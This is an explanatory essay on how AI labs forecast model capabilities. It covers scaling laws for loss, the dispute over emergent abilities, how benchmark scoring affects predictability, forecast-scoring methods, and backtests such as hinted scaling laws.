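# Do structured internal processes at AI labs improve their forecasts of model capabilities?

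## What a capability forecast is and how its accuracy can be judged

A capability forecast is a dated statement, written before anyone has taken the measurement, of what an AI model will be able to do or what it will score on a test. Labs, the companies that train the largest models, want such forecasts partly because training is expensive and they would like to know what a model will be able to do before they pay to train it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for governments, estimate that the computing for a leading model costs about $500 million and expect $1–10 billion for the next generation. Labs would also like to know whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack.

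To forecast capabilities, labs extrapolate from small models and test on a schedule, and some also record their predictions and check them later. Checking whether a given forecast came true is easier than establishing whether these procedures make forecasts more accurate. The latter is hardest for abilities that smaller models do not show, because forecasters have the least past evidence about them.

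### Making and measuring a large model

The first stage of building a language model is pre-training. The model predicts each next piece of text in an enormous collection, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to gradually reduce its errors. The average error is called the loss. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Bengio and colleagues report that the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOPs, and compute for the biggest models has grown about fivefold a year. Pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months.

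Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pre-training. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which good answers earn a reward. A growing share of recent improvement has come from this stage, and forecasts based only on pre-training do not account for it.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of marking them, and a model's accuracy is the share it gets right. The score depends partly on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and tuning that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. For example, models scored much higher at adding large numbers once testers prompted them to work step by step.

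Predicting a model's loss is different from predicting its accuracy on a particular skill. Loss is averaged over a vast amount of text, and a fitted curve called a scaling law often predicts it closely before the training run. Accuracy on a particular skill may not follow such a curve. An early paper on this contrast, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), reported that general performance rose smoothly with scale while some specific abilities appeared abruptly. A capability is called emergent if smaller models show it at chance level or not at all and larger ones show it clearly. Researchers dispute how unpredictable these jumps are, but Bengio and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably predict when a specific capability will appear.

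Another common measure is the time horizon, which the evaluation nonprofit METR defines as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled people attempt over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and METR estimates how long each one takes an expert. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve for the model's chance of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% (or 80%). The time horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model can be left alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

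The figure is also not very exact. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. One of the measure's main authors complained in a note published by METR (2026) that many readers overstate its precision. By May 2026 METR was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had, and it has since added longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the horizon of the best recent models at about a working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Even so, METR's own account of the update that added longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are getting harder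 to measure.

### Three practices

The oldest of the procedures is extrapolation from small runs. A lab trains a series of models, called a model ladder, using the same recipe with increasing amounts of compute. It then fits a curve to the results and extends it to the size of model it plans to build. *Signal and Noise* (2025) calls such small experiments "ubiquitous" in language-model development, and they are often used for routine decisions, such as which mixture of data to train on. The predictions can extend far beyond the small runs. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute.

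The second practice is an evaluation pipeline, in which the lab runs a fixed set of tests at set points and sends the results to people who can delay a release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's safety policy, which promises "maximal capability evaluations" before deployment and a go/no-go decision in which senior leadership reviews the safeguards. A pipeline like this measures capabilities rather than forecasting them, but it produces comparable scores that forecasters can use to estimate a trend and check earlier predictions.

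The third is to record predictions and revisit them afterwards. OpenAI registered forecasts of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, before training finished. It also said it planned to register predictions "across various capabilities" before future large runs began, and hoped the rest of the field would do the same.

### Lead time

A lab can make a forecast before training, during training, or after training but before evaluation or release. For GPT-4, OpenAI predicted the final loss shortly after the run had started, without using partial results, and based its HumanEval forecasts only on information available before training. These forecasts count as made during training if classified by date, but before training if classified by the information they used. An outsider could in principle check when a forecast was made, but has to take the lab's word for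 what its forecasters had looked at.

A warning before training is more useful than a measurement after it because the lab still has more choices. A lab that expects a dangerous skill can shrink the model, change the data, postpone the run, or have tighter security in place by the time the model exists. Once training is over, the lab has spent the money and the model is on its servers, where staff may already be using it. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it concentrated on extrapolating capability trends and covered the next six months, because some of the risks can arise before a model is public. Measurement is also slow. A time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks.

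False alarms and missed warnings can also have very different consequences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, gives the example of forecasting whether a model will memorise a particular passage from its training data. A false alarm wastes a cheap trial run, while a missed warning means training the full model and then finding that it leaks the passage.

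Early forecasts are normally harder. Someone who has the finished model should do better than someone forecasting six months before the training run, when the post-training recipe may not exist yet. Two forecasting methods can therefore be compared fairly only at the same lead time, and a lab that improves its record by forecasting later has not improved anything that matters for safety.

### What would show improvement

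To show that a process improves forecasts, a lab needs a dated prediction, an outcome clear enough to check, a score, and a rival forecast that the process has to beat.

The date on a forecast guards against hindsight, which can mislead even honest forecasters. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes a search for early signs of an ability that appears suddenly, using 466 small training runs, in some of which the ability was blocked from appearing. One family of signals looked extremely strong at first but failed a confirmation test whose terms the researchers had fixed in advance. Without that test, they would presumably have reported the signals as a success.

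Clear outcomes are easy to get for tasks that a computer can mark and much harder to get for other tasks. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff graded the results in terms such as "borderline above the bar", according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. People could easily disagree about whether a forecast that models would "become good at designing evaluations" had come true.

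A numerical forecast can be checked against later measurements. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* revisits a prediction, made with data up to April 2026, of models' time horizon on tasks they do without writing out their reasoning. The median forecast was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by September 2026, and its horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The measurement is rough, with an outer range of 8 minutes to an hour, but even the bottom of that range is above 7 minutes, so progress was faster than the median forecast. However, a median leaves half the probability for earlier dates, so one early arrival does not show that the method was bad, or whether another method would have missed by less.

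#### Scoring a number

The simplest score is absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome. If a lab predicts 70% on a benchmark and the model gets 65%, the absolute error is 5 percentage points. Time horizons grow exponentially, so it makes more sense to measure their forecast errors in doublings. If a lab predicts 8 hours and the outcome is 16, the forecast is off by one doubling, or about three and a half months of progress at the recent pace.

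Absolute error takes no account of how easy the forecast was. Skill does:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of the comparator)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1. Matching the comparator gives 0, and doing worse gives a negative number.

Suppose a lab has built four models, each with ten times the compute of the last, and they scored 40%, 48%, 56% and 64% on a coding benchmark. Its forecasting team spends two months on a series of small models of increasing size and predicts that the fifth model will score 76%. It scores 74%, so the lab could fairly call the forecast close. But extending the trend of 8 points per model would have given 72%, which is also off by 2 points. Skill is therefore 1 − 2/2 = 0, meaning the two months of work made the forecast no more accurate than extending the trend.

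Suppose the same team also forecasts the model's score on a second benchmark, on which all four earlier models scored zero. The straight line gives a forecast of zero, the team predicts 20%, and the model scores 30%.

| Benchmark | Earlier scores | Trend line | Team's forecast | Outcome | Team's error | Trend's error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40, 48, 56, 64 | 72 | 76 | 74 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
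| New ability | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 0.67 |

The second forecast is much more impressive than the first, even though its error is five times as large. Small errors on steadily rising benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of whether a lab can anticipate an emergent capability.

A weak comparator can inflate a forecast's skill score. If the lab had measured its coding forecast against the assumption that the new model would only equal the last one, at 64%, the comparator's error would have been 10 points and the same forecast would have had a skill of 0.8. A single result is weak evidence whatever the comparator. On a benchmark of 100 independent tasks, a score of 74% has a standard error of about 4.4 points from chance alone, more than twice the forecast's error in the example.

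#### Scoring a probability

Many forecasts concern events, such as whether a model will pass a given test by March, and come as probabilities. The usual score for these is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and what happened, with 1 standing for "it happened" and 0 for "it did not":

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not, and a forecaster who says 50% to everything always scores 0.25. Because the difference is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying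 100%.

Skill is calculated the same way for capability forecasts. Say a lab gives 80% to each of five events and four occur, for a Brier score of 0.16. An outsider who gave 70% to each gets 0.17. The lab's skill relative to the outsider is 1 − 0.16/0.17, or about 0.06, which is a small improvement.

Judging warnings also requires measuring false alarms, because a method that gives a warning for every training run never misses a capability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* therefore reports lead time only under a cap on false alarms. To measure them, the researchers created training runs in which the capability could not appear, either by withholding data or by altering the network.

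### When the process does not deserve the credit

A lab might pass all of these tests even if its procedures contribute little to its accuracy. One possible reason is private information. Staff know how much compute the next run will get, what data will go into it and how the last experiments turned out, so even an employee's informal guess might beat the forecast of an outsider who has only a trend line. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some idea of how large this information gap can be, though it assesses the speed of Anthropic's research and not the quality of its forecasts. METR saw a great deal of internal evidence, and Anthropic then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. The best way to isolate the effect of a process would be to compare its forecasts with those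 of a colleague who has the same information but doesn't follow the process.

A lab's forecasts are also hard to judge because the lab has some control over the outcome. It can keep working on a model until it reaches the predicted score. Bengio and colleagues report that developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets the specifications they want. Developers can also adjust what the model studies. OpenAI, for example, included part of the training set of GSM-8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, in GPT-4's pre-training data, and disclosed this. Building towards a target is legitimate, but when a prediction is also a target, its accuracy mostly shows whether the lab can carry out a plan. A lab that can do this may still be unable to predict abilities nobody was aiming for. Forecasts of skills the lab did not train for, on tests its developers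 had not seen, would be better evidence.

Selective publication is the hardest of these for an outsider to detect. If a lab makes 20 forecasts, gets 6 of them right to within 2 points and publishes only those 6, its public record is perfect but its true hit rate is 30%. Milder forms can occur without bad faith, since a paper has room for only so many graphs. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI sorted most of the HumanEval problems into six groups by difficulty and plotted the forecast for one of them. It did say in the text that the forecasts for the other five were almost as accurate, and that GPT-4 had fallen short of the prediction on the easiest group. Readers can take a miss like that into account only when a lab chooses to report it. The remedy is to publish the full list of forecasts before the results are in, or at least to lodge it with someone outside the company, so that others can tell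 if a forecast is later left out.

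## Why training loss is predictable when particular skills may not be

A language model's loss falls so regularly as training compute grows that a lab can use small models to estimate the loss of much larger ones. Benchmark scores come from the same model predictions, but scoring those predictions can remove much of the regularity. Since 2022, researchers have argued about how many sudden jumps in ability come from the scoring and how many from changes in the models themselves.

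### The formula for loss

To forecast GPT-4's loss, OpenAI fitted a scaling law of this form:

L(C) = a·C^b + c

L is the final loss and C is the training compute. The exponent b is negative, so C^b shrinks as compute grows, and it shrinks faster the further b is from zero. The coefficient a scales C^b. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute.

Some loss always remains because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody who reads "she ordered a cup of" can be sure whether "tea" or "coffee" comes next, however good their English. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states that a model's loss equals the uncertainty in the text itself plus the error the model adds by getting the odds wrong. Training can reduce only the added error. Researchers have to estimate the text's uncertainty, and *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*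 (2026) puts it at 0.317 nats per byte for recent text (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). The best model in that comparison had a loss of 0.334. If the estimate is right, about 95% of that model's loss is unavoidable, and only the other 5% separates it from a perfect predictor.

An invented example shows how the extrapolation works. A lab trains three models with 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOPs and measures losses of 2.600, 2.394 and 2.231. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.206 and the second by 0.163, about 79% as much. Under the formula this ratio stays constant, so the next four tenfold increases should lower the loss by 0.130, 0.103, 0.082 and 0.065. That gives a forecast of 1.851 for a model with 10²⁶ FLOPs. The fitted formula gives the same answer. If C counts compute in units of 10²⁰ FLOPs, then a is 1, b is −0.1 and c is 1.6, and the large model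 uses a million units:

L = 1,000,000^(−0.1) + 1.6 = 0.251 + 1.6 = 1.851

The constant matters a great deal over this distance. Without it, a power law fitted to the same three models predicts a loss of about 1.64 for the large model and 1.52 after another tenfold increase, which is below the floor. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, an online tool for exploring such fits, includes a warning that fits without a constant predict too low a loss at very large compute. Extrapolation also magnifies small measurement errors. If the third model's loss were measured 0.005 too high, the forecast would rise by eight times as much, to 1.892, so a lab needs more than three models and preferably repeated runs.

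With enough care, the method works on real models. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 is one example. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the notes to one of a series of openly released models, describes a recent one. Marin registered a forecast in advance, using 300 times less compute than the largest run, and came within 0.2% of that run's final loss.

Training loss can fall smoothly even if a model learns each skill suddenly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) treats a model as learning many separate skills one by one, each in a single step, starting with those that help most often in predicting text. Suppose the skills lower the loss by 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. A model with the first 10 skills can lower its loss by about another 0.095 by learning all the others, and a model with the first 100 can lower it by about another 0.010. Learning ten times as many skills cuts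 the avoidable loss to roughly a tenth, which is a power law, so a lab could predict the loss curve without knowing which skill the model will learn next.

### From average loss to one skill

Pre-training loss gives equal weight to every token, the word or piece of a word that a model predicts at each step. Some tokens require hard reasoning and others only spelling. In a 100-token solution to a puzzle, for example, just five tokens might depend on working out the answer. If the loss on each of those five falls from 2.0 to 0.2, the chance of getting all five right rises from under 0.01% to 37%, but the average loss falls by only 0.09. Slightly better prediction of the other 95 tokens would lower the average by the same amount without improving the model's chance of solving the puzzle.

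Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, found the same problem in real models. They trained two series of models with the same architecture and data sources but mixed the data in different proportions. At equal compute, the two series got different scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Publicly available models with the same average loss also scored differently on BBH and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

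The proposed remedy, the capability salience vector, is a list of weights, one for each token in 550 sample texts. A small language model generates the weights, and an algorithm adjusts them until the weighted loss tracks existing models' benchmark scores. An S-shaped curve then converts weighted loss into a predicted score. In a puzzle about people swapping coloured balls, the heaviest weights fell on the words that a model can predict only by working out who holds which ball.

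Ge and colleagues fitted the weights mainly on smaller models and tested them on larger ones. Their published squared errors correspond to these typical misses, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Using weighted loss | Using plain average loss |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.8 | 15.5 |
| BBH | 4.8 | 24.1 |
| GSM-8K | 7.9 | 27.3 |
| HellaSwag | 6.7 | 5.6 |

The plain average did slightly better on HellaSwag, perhaps because choosing a likely continuation is close to what pre-training already measures, but weighting the tokens did much better on the other benchmarks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also found that averaging discards information that a better forecasting method could use. But the token weights are learned from differences between models' scores, so if every available model scores zero on a skill, the lab cannot use the method to find which tokens to watch.

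### From probabilities to marks

Even a lab that looks at the right tokens still has to convert probabilities into scores. In one common way of scoring multiple-choice tests, the evaluator treats the listed answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice, and awards 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed this calculation stage by stage for five model families on twelve benchmarks.

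Researchers measured how closely the result for each question followed training compute, using a correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement. On a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. The share of questions above that level fell to 40% when they measured the correct answer's probability relative to the other listed options. It fell further when they scored each answer as simply right or wrong.

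Wrong options affect the score because a model is marked right only if the correct option gets the highest probability. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model is marked right. If one wrong option gets more than 0.4, the model is marked wrong. A larger model can therefore score lower than a small one even when it gives the correct answer more probability. Suppose the small model puts 2% of its total probability on the correct answer and 1% on the most likely wrong one, while the larger model puts 6% and 9%. The correct answer is three times as likely under the larger model, but the mark falls from 1 to 0.

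Averaging over many questions does not cancel these effects, because shifting probability between two wrong options matters only when one of them is nearly as probable as the correct answer. A forecaster would have to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, which offers some hope of doing this. But for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

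Tests in which the model writes out its own answer have no listed rivals, but they have a different problem if the answer takes many steps and only a perfect result counts. If a task has 20 steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^20:

| Success per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
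| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 70% to 80% barely changes the task score, while raising it from 90% to 98% takes the score from 12% to 67%. Steady progress on each step therefore appears on a graph of task scores as a long flat stretch followed by a sharp rise.

A small test makes the flat stretch look flatter. At 80% accuracy per step, a model should solve about one task in 87, so it has a 31% chance of solving none on a test of 100 tasks. At 70% per step, the lab would need about 1,250 tasks to expect a single success. A model that scores zero may therefore be close to solving the tasks or unable to do them at all.

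### The dispute over emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave emergence its standard definition and collected dozens of examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of simple arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOPs. On MMLU, models trained with around 10²² FLOPs did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3–5 × 10²³ FLOPs did much better.

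Experts can be misled when a skill doesn't improve as models grow. Even the largest GPT-3 model failed Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance with about eight times as much compute and without the major changes they had proposed. The benefit of a training technique can also depend on model size. Fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or fewer worse at new tasks but improved models with about 100 billion, so a lab that had tried it only on small models would have had good reason to drop it.

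Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring explained part of this. On six tasks with sudden jumps, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. However, they could not tell from this at what scale the score would jump. They also doubted that all-or-nothing marking of long answers was the full explanation, because jumps occurred on classification tasks too.

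In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued much more strongly in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that apparent jumps in ability come from how answers are scored. They began with the calculation above. If loss falls as a power law, the probability of each correct token rises smoothly, and requiring a whole string of correct tokens turns that rise into a jump. They then tested the idea on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of requiring a perfect answer, the jump became a gradual improvement. Even the smallest models beat chance under the strict marking when tested on many more problems.

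They also examined jumps that other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92% occurred under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice marking, which give no partial credit. They produced artificial jumps in image models by counting an image as correctly reconstructed only if its error fell below a cutoff. They concluded that some reported cases of emergence came from the analysis, but they did not rule out real emergence.

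Du, Zeng and colleagues replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) with evidence that some jumps remain when the metric changes. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of data, and plotted scores against loss instead of model size. Models of different sizes with the same loss got almost the same scores. This is consistent with Ge and colleagues' finding that models with equal loss can get different scores, because those models were trained on different data.

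Du and colleagues found that scores on most of their twelve benchmarks rose steadily from the start. On MMLU, GSM-8K and two Chinese-language equivalents, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. For MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, they also measured the probability of the correct option, which gives partial credit, and it too stayed flat until the loss reached that threshold.

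Du and colleagues object to the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues used in the 2023 paper to smooth out jumps on multiple-choice tasks. For a question with four options, the version Du and colleagues use adds up the squared errors on all four. A model that is always certain of option A scores 1.5 on average, and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, though neither does better than chance. A smooth fall from 1.5 to 0.75 therefore looks like progress towards the skill when the model has only become less overconfident. I would not extend this objection to arithmetic, where counting wrong tokens does measure partial success.

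​

A more recent paper, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026), points to a cause inside the models. The researchers studied small public models of five sizes, with each size trained ten times from different random starting points. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, some of the smaller models never succeeded, all of the larger ones did, and the moment of success varied from run to run. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. The jump coincided with the model learning which earlier tokens to draw on. When the researchers transplanted those attention patterns into the copy saved just before the jump, they recovered most of the ability.

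These models had at most 410 million parameters and the tests were very simple, so the result may not carry over to a leading lab's models. But it does show that a continuous measure can stay flat before a jump. Chance also affects a model ladder's results. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that runs of the same size on an addition task fell into a successful cluster and an unsuccessful one. The researchers could get either a smooth curve or a sudden jump from the same experiment by choosing different random starting points.

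### Which jumps a better metric would reveal

A lab can anticipate a jump if it results from all-or-nothing marking and the small models already manage some of the steps. It can mark steps separately, give partial credit, or run enough problems to detect rare successes. These methods give a warning but not necessarily an accurate score. If the lab forecasts 97% success per step on a 20-step task and the model achieves 95%, the forecast for the whole task is 54% and the result is 36%, so an error of 2 percentage points per step becomes an error of 18 for the task. The lab also has to choose its metric beforehand, because it could find a smooth curve for almost any jump after the fact if it had enough metrics to pick from.

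Partial credit helps less with multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 that the Brier score, which gives partial credit, did little to restore the link between scores and compute, because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. Fitting accuracy directly to compute can still work under controlled conditions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports a simple law relating accuracy to training budget for models with a fixed ratio of training data to model size.

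If an ability has a loss threshold, even a finer score shows no improvement until a model crosses it. The loss formula can predict how much compute that will take, but only if the lab knows the threshold. In the invented example, a threshold of 2.2 corresponds to about 1.7 × 10²² FLOPs. The largest of the three small models, at 2.231, would still score at chance, and a model with less than twice its compute would start to improve. If the threshold were 2.1, the lab would need about 10²³ FLOPs, six times as much. All three small models would score at chance in either case, so the lab could not use their scores to tell which threshold is right. It also cannot use the figure of 2.2 from Du and colleagues, because losses are not comparable between models trained on different text or with different ways of dividing it into tokens. The lab has to find the threshold from a model of its own that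 has already crossed it, so it can use the threshold to forecast later models but not the first. Recent methods try to make forecasts from scores near zero, for example by giving small models hints (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026, *Hinted Scaling Laws*).

When success depends partly on the random starting point, the lab can repeat its small training runs and forecast a probability instead of a score. But it will usually train the large model only once, so even a good forecast may leave it unsure how that model will perform.

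Real tasks can combine these problems. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps, and small models complete each of the first 19 steps 99% of the time but never complete the last. Their success rate on the whole attack is zero. If the lab scores each step separately, it can see that only one skill is missing, but it can't predict from those scores when a larger model will gain that skill. If a larger model then completes the last step 90% of the time, its success rate on the whole attack rises to 74%.

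## Experiments that predict a large model's scores from smaller ones

Researchers can test a forecasting method on a series of existing models by hiding the largest model's score, predicting it from the smaller models and checking the prediction. A test like this, on known outcomes, is called a backtest. Its main advantage is that two methods can use exactly the same data, so private information cannot explain why one does better. Published results range from average errors of about 2 percentage points to a finding that most benchmarks follow no simple trend.

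### Fitting a curve to the scores

The simplest approach is to ignore loss and fit a curve to the benchmark scores themselves. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple did this with 130 training runs, the largest of which produced a model with 17 billion parameters. For each benchmark they fitted the formula

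−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is the share of questions the model gets right, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for that benchmark. Suppose one model scores 20% and another, with ten times the compute, scores 30%. Then −log Q falls from 1.61 to 1.20, which is about 75% of its earlier value. Under the formula every further tenfold increase shrinks it by the same proportion, so the next two models should score 41% and 51%. For multiple-choice tests the researchers first remove the effect of guessing. A score of 40% on a test with four options counts as 20%, because the model is 15 points above chance out of a possible 75.

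They fitted the constants on runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points. Errors on individual benchmarks ranged from half a point on SciQ, a set of school science questions, to 5.6 points on GSM-8K. A more flexible curve that allows for one change of trend had an average error of 2.5 points.

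Krajewski and colleagues also compared their direct formula with a common two-step method, which first predicts the probability a larger model will assign to the correct answers and then converts that probability into a score. The second step magnifies any error in the first. In this comparison, the direct formula missed by 1.5 points on average, while the two versions of the two-step method they tried missed by 4.4 and 4.7.

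The formula was compared only with fitted curves, so the results do not show how much better it is than a simpler rule. But an error of 2 points is probably small relative to the improvement it had to predict. In the invented example, 6.7 times more compute raises a score from 41% to 49%, so a forecast of no change would be off by about 8 points.

The researchers extended the formula to models trained on more text than is optimal for their size, which labs often do because smaller models are cheaper to run. The extended formula treats model size and amount of data separately. Its average error was 0.9 points on the runs used for fitting and 1.8 points on the held-out runs.

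The direct formula cannot be fitted to scores of zero, which have no finite logarithm, and scores near chance are so noisy that Krajewski and colleagues left out every run less than 5 points above chance. They found that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs by benchmark. A lab could use the formula to predict how fast an existing ability will improve, but not when a new one will appear.

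### Making the benchmark easier by degrees

van Adrichem and colleagues, at Stanford, designed hinted scaling laws for the case in which small models score near zero. They give the models help with each problem, measure how scores rise as the help increases, and use that relationship to predict how a larger model will do with no help. The amount of help is the hint level, H. At H = 0 the benchmark is unchanged.

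They tried three kinds of hint:

- Masking puts a worked solution in the prompt with some of its words hidden. At H = 0.5, half the words are visible.
- Truncation shows only the beginning of the solution. At H = 0.5, the model gets the first half.
- Logit mixing uses a stronger model as a teacher. Both models score each possible next token, and the program adds the scores together, giving the teacher more weight as H rises.

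A model could copy the answer from the hint instead of solving the problem, so the researchers removed final answers from the solutions used for masking and truncation. Answers remained in 4 of 600 solutions on one benchmark and 2 of 1,760 on another.

They then fitted one formula to all the models at all the hint levels:

score = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of training compute, or of parameter count where compute is unavailable. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A is the highest score the curve can reach, L is its lower end, and F is the floor, the score models get until the ability appears. The formula adds compute and hints inside the brackets, so a fixed amount of hint always has the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute.

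An invented example with a floor of zero and a ceiling of 100% shows why this helps:

| Share of solution visible | Model with 10²⁰ FLOPs | Model with 10²¹ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 2% | 12% |
| 50% | 12% | 50% |
| 60% | 27% | 73% |
| 70% | 50% | 88% |

Without hints, both models would probably solve at most one of 100 test problems, which is too few to show a trend. Their scores do show a trend when they see part of the solution. The larger model scores 12% with 30% of the solution visible, and the smaller one needs 50% to do as well. A tenfold increase in compute therefore helps as much as showing another 20% of the solution, and a thousandfold increase helps as much as showing another 60%. A model with 10²³ FLOPs should score 27% without hints, the same as the 10²⁰-FLOP model with 60% of the solution visible. This forecast assumes that each tenfold increase in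 compute keeps having the same effect up to 10²³ FLOPs.

#### Results on one model ladder

The main test used Delphi, a series of open models that Marin released, trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. The largest model scores 25.9% on GSM-8K, while every model below 10²² FLOPs scores between about 0.5% and 2%. When half of each solution is masked, however, every model of at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs scores above 7%.

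Van Adrichem and colleagues used logit mixing to forecast the largest model's score from models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, a thousandth of the largest model's compute. The forecast was within 3 points of the actual score. A standard scaling law, fitted to the same small models' scores without hints, gave a forecast 13 points too low. Adding models of up to 10²² FLOPs improved the scaling law's forecast by only a point.

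Whether the standard law's forecast is too high or too low depends on which models are used to fit it. When the researchers used only the three smallest models, which had at least 5,600 times less compute than the target, the forecast was too high. Both fits use scores of only a percent or two, where random variation can determine whether the curve turns upwards early or late.

The choice of hint also mattered. Delphi models below 10²² FLOPs could make little use of a written solution, scoring at most 12% with truncation even when the prompt included the whole solution except the answer. Over gaps of more than tenfold, forecasts were much too low with masking alone and much too high with truncation alone, so averaging the two worked better than either. Part of that success may be luck, since large errors in opposite directions may not always cancel.

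Logit mixing was steadier, with an average error of 3.3 points over nine choices of which small models to include. But that accuracy depended on training extra copies of the small models from different random starting points and averaging their scores. With only the original copy at most sizes, the average error was 10.2 points.

#### Results on other models

The researchers also tested masking and truncation on families of finished models from Alibaba (Qwen) and Google (Gemma). The benchmarks were AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and 176 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions written by experts. Across the reported families and benchmarks, including Delphi, hinting reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. Under the formula given earlier, this is a skill of about 0.8 relative to a standard law given the same models.

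Some of the standard law's forecasts were far off. It predicted from two small Qwen2.5 models that the largest would score nearly 100% on AIME, but that model scored 12%. The average of masking and truncation was off by 3 points. This average beat the standard law in 17 of 19 comparisons, but those comparisons cover only five targets, because the researchers predicted each target several times from different numbers of small models.

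The main results leave out several pairs of models and benchmarks:

| Models | AIME | HLE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Main results | Appendix only |
| Gemma-3 | Main results | Appendix only |
| Qwen3 | Appendix only | Main results |
| Qwen3.5 | Not run | Main results |

The researchers excluded a pair from the main results if all models in the family scored zero or all scored above zero. The second condition removes cases where a standard law already has a trend to extend, such as Qwen3 on AIME, where even the smallest model scored 13%. The exclusions therefore make the standard law look worse than it would on a broader set of benchmarks, though hinting is meant for the cases that remain.

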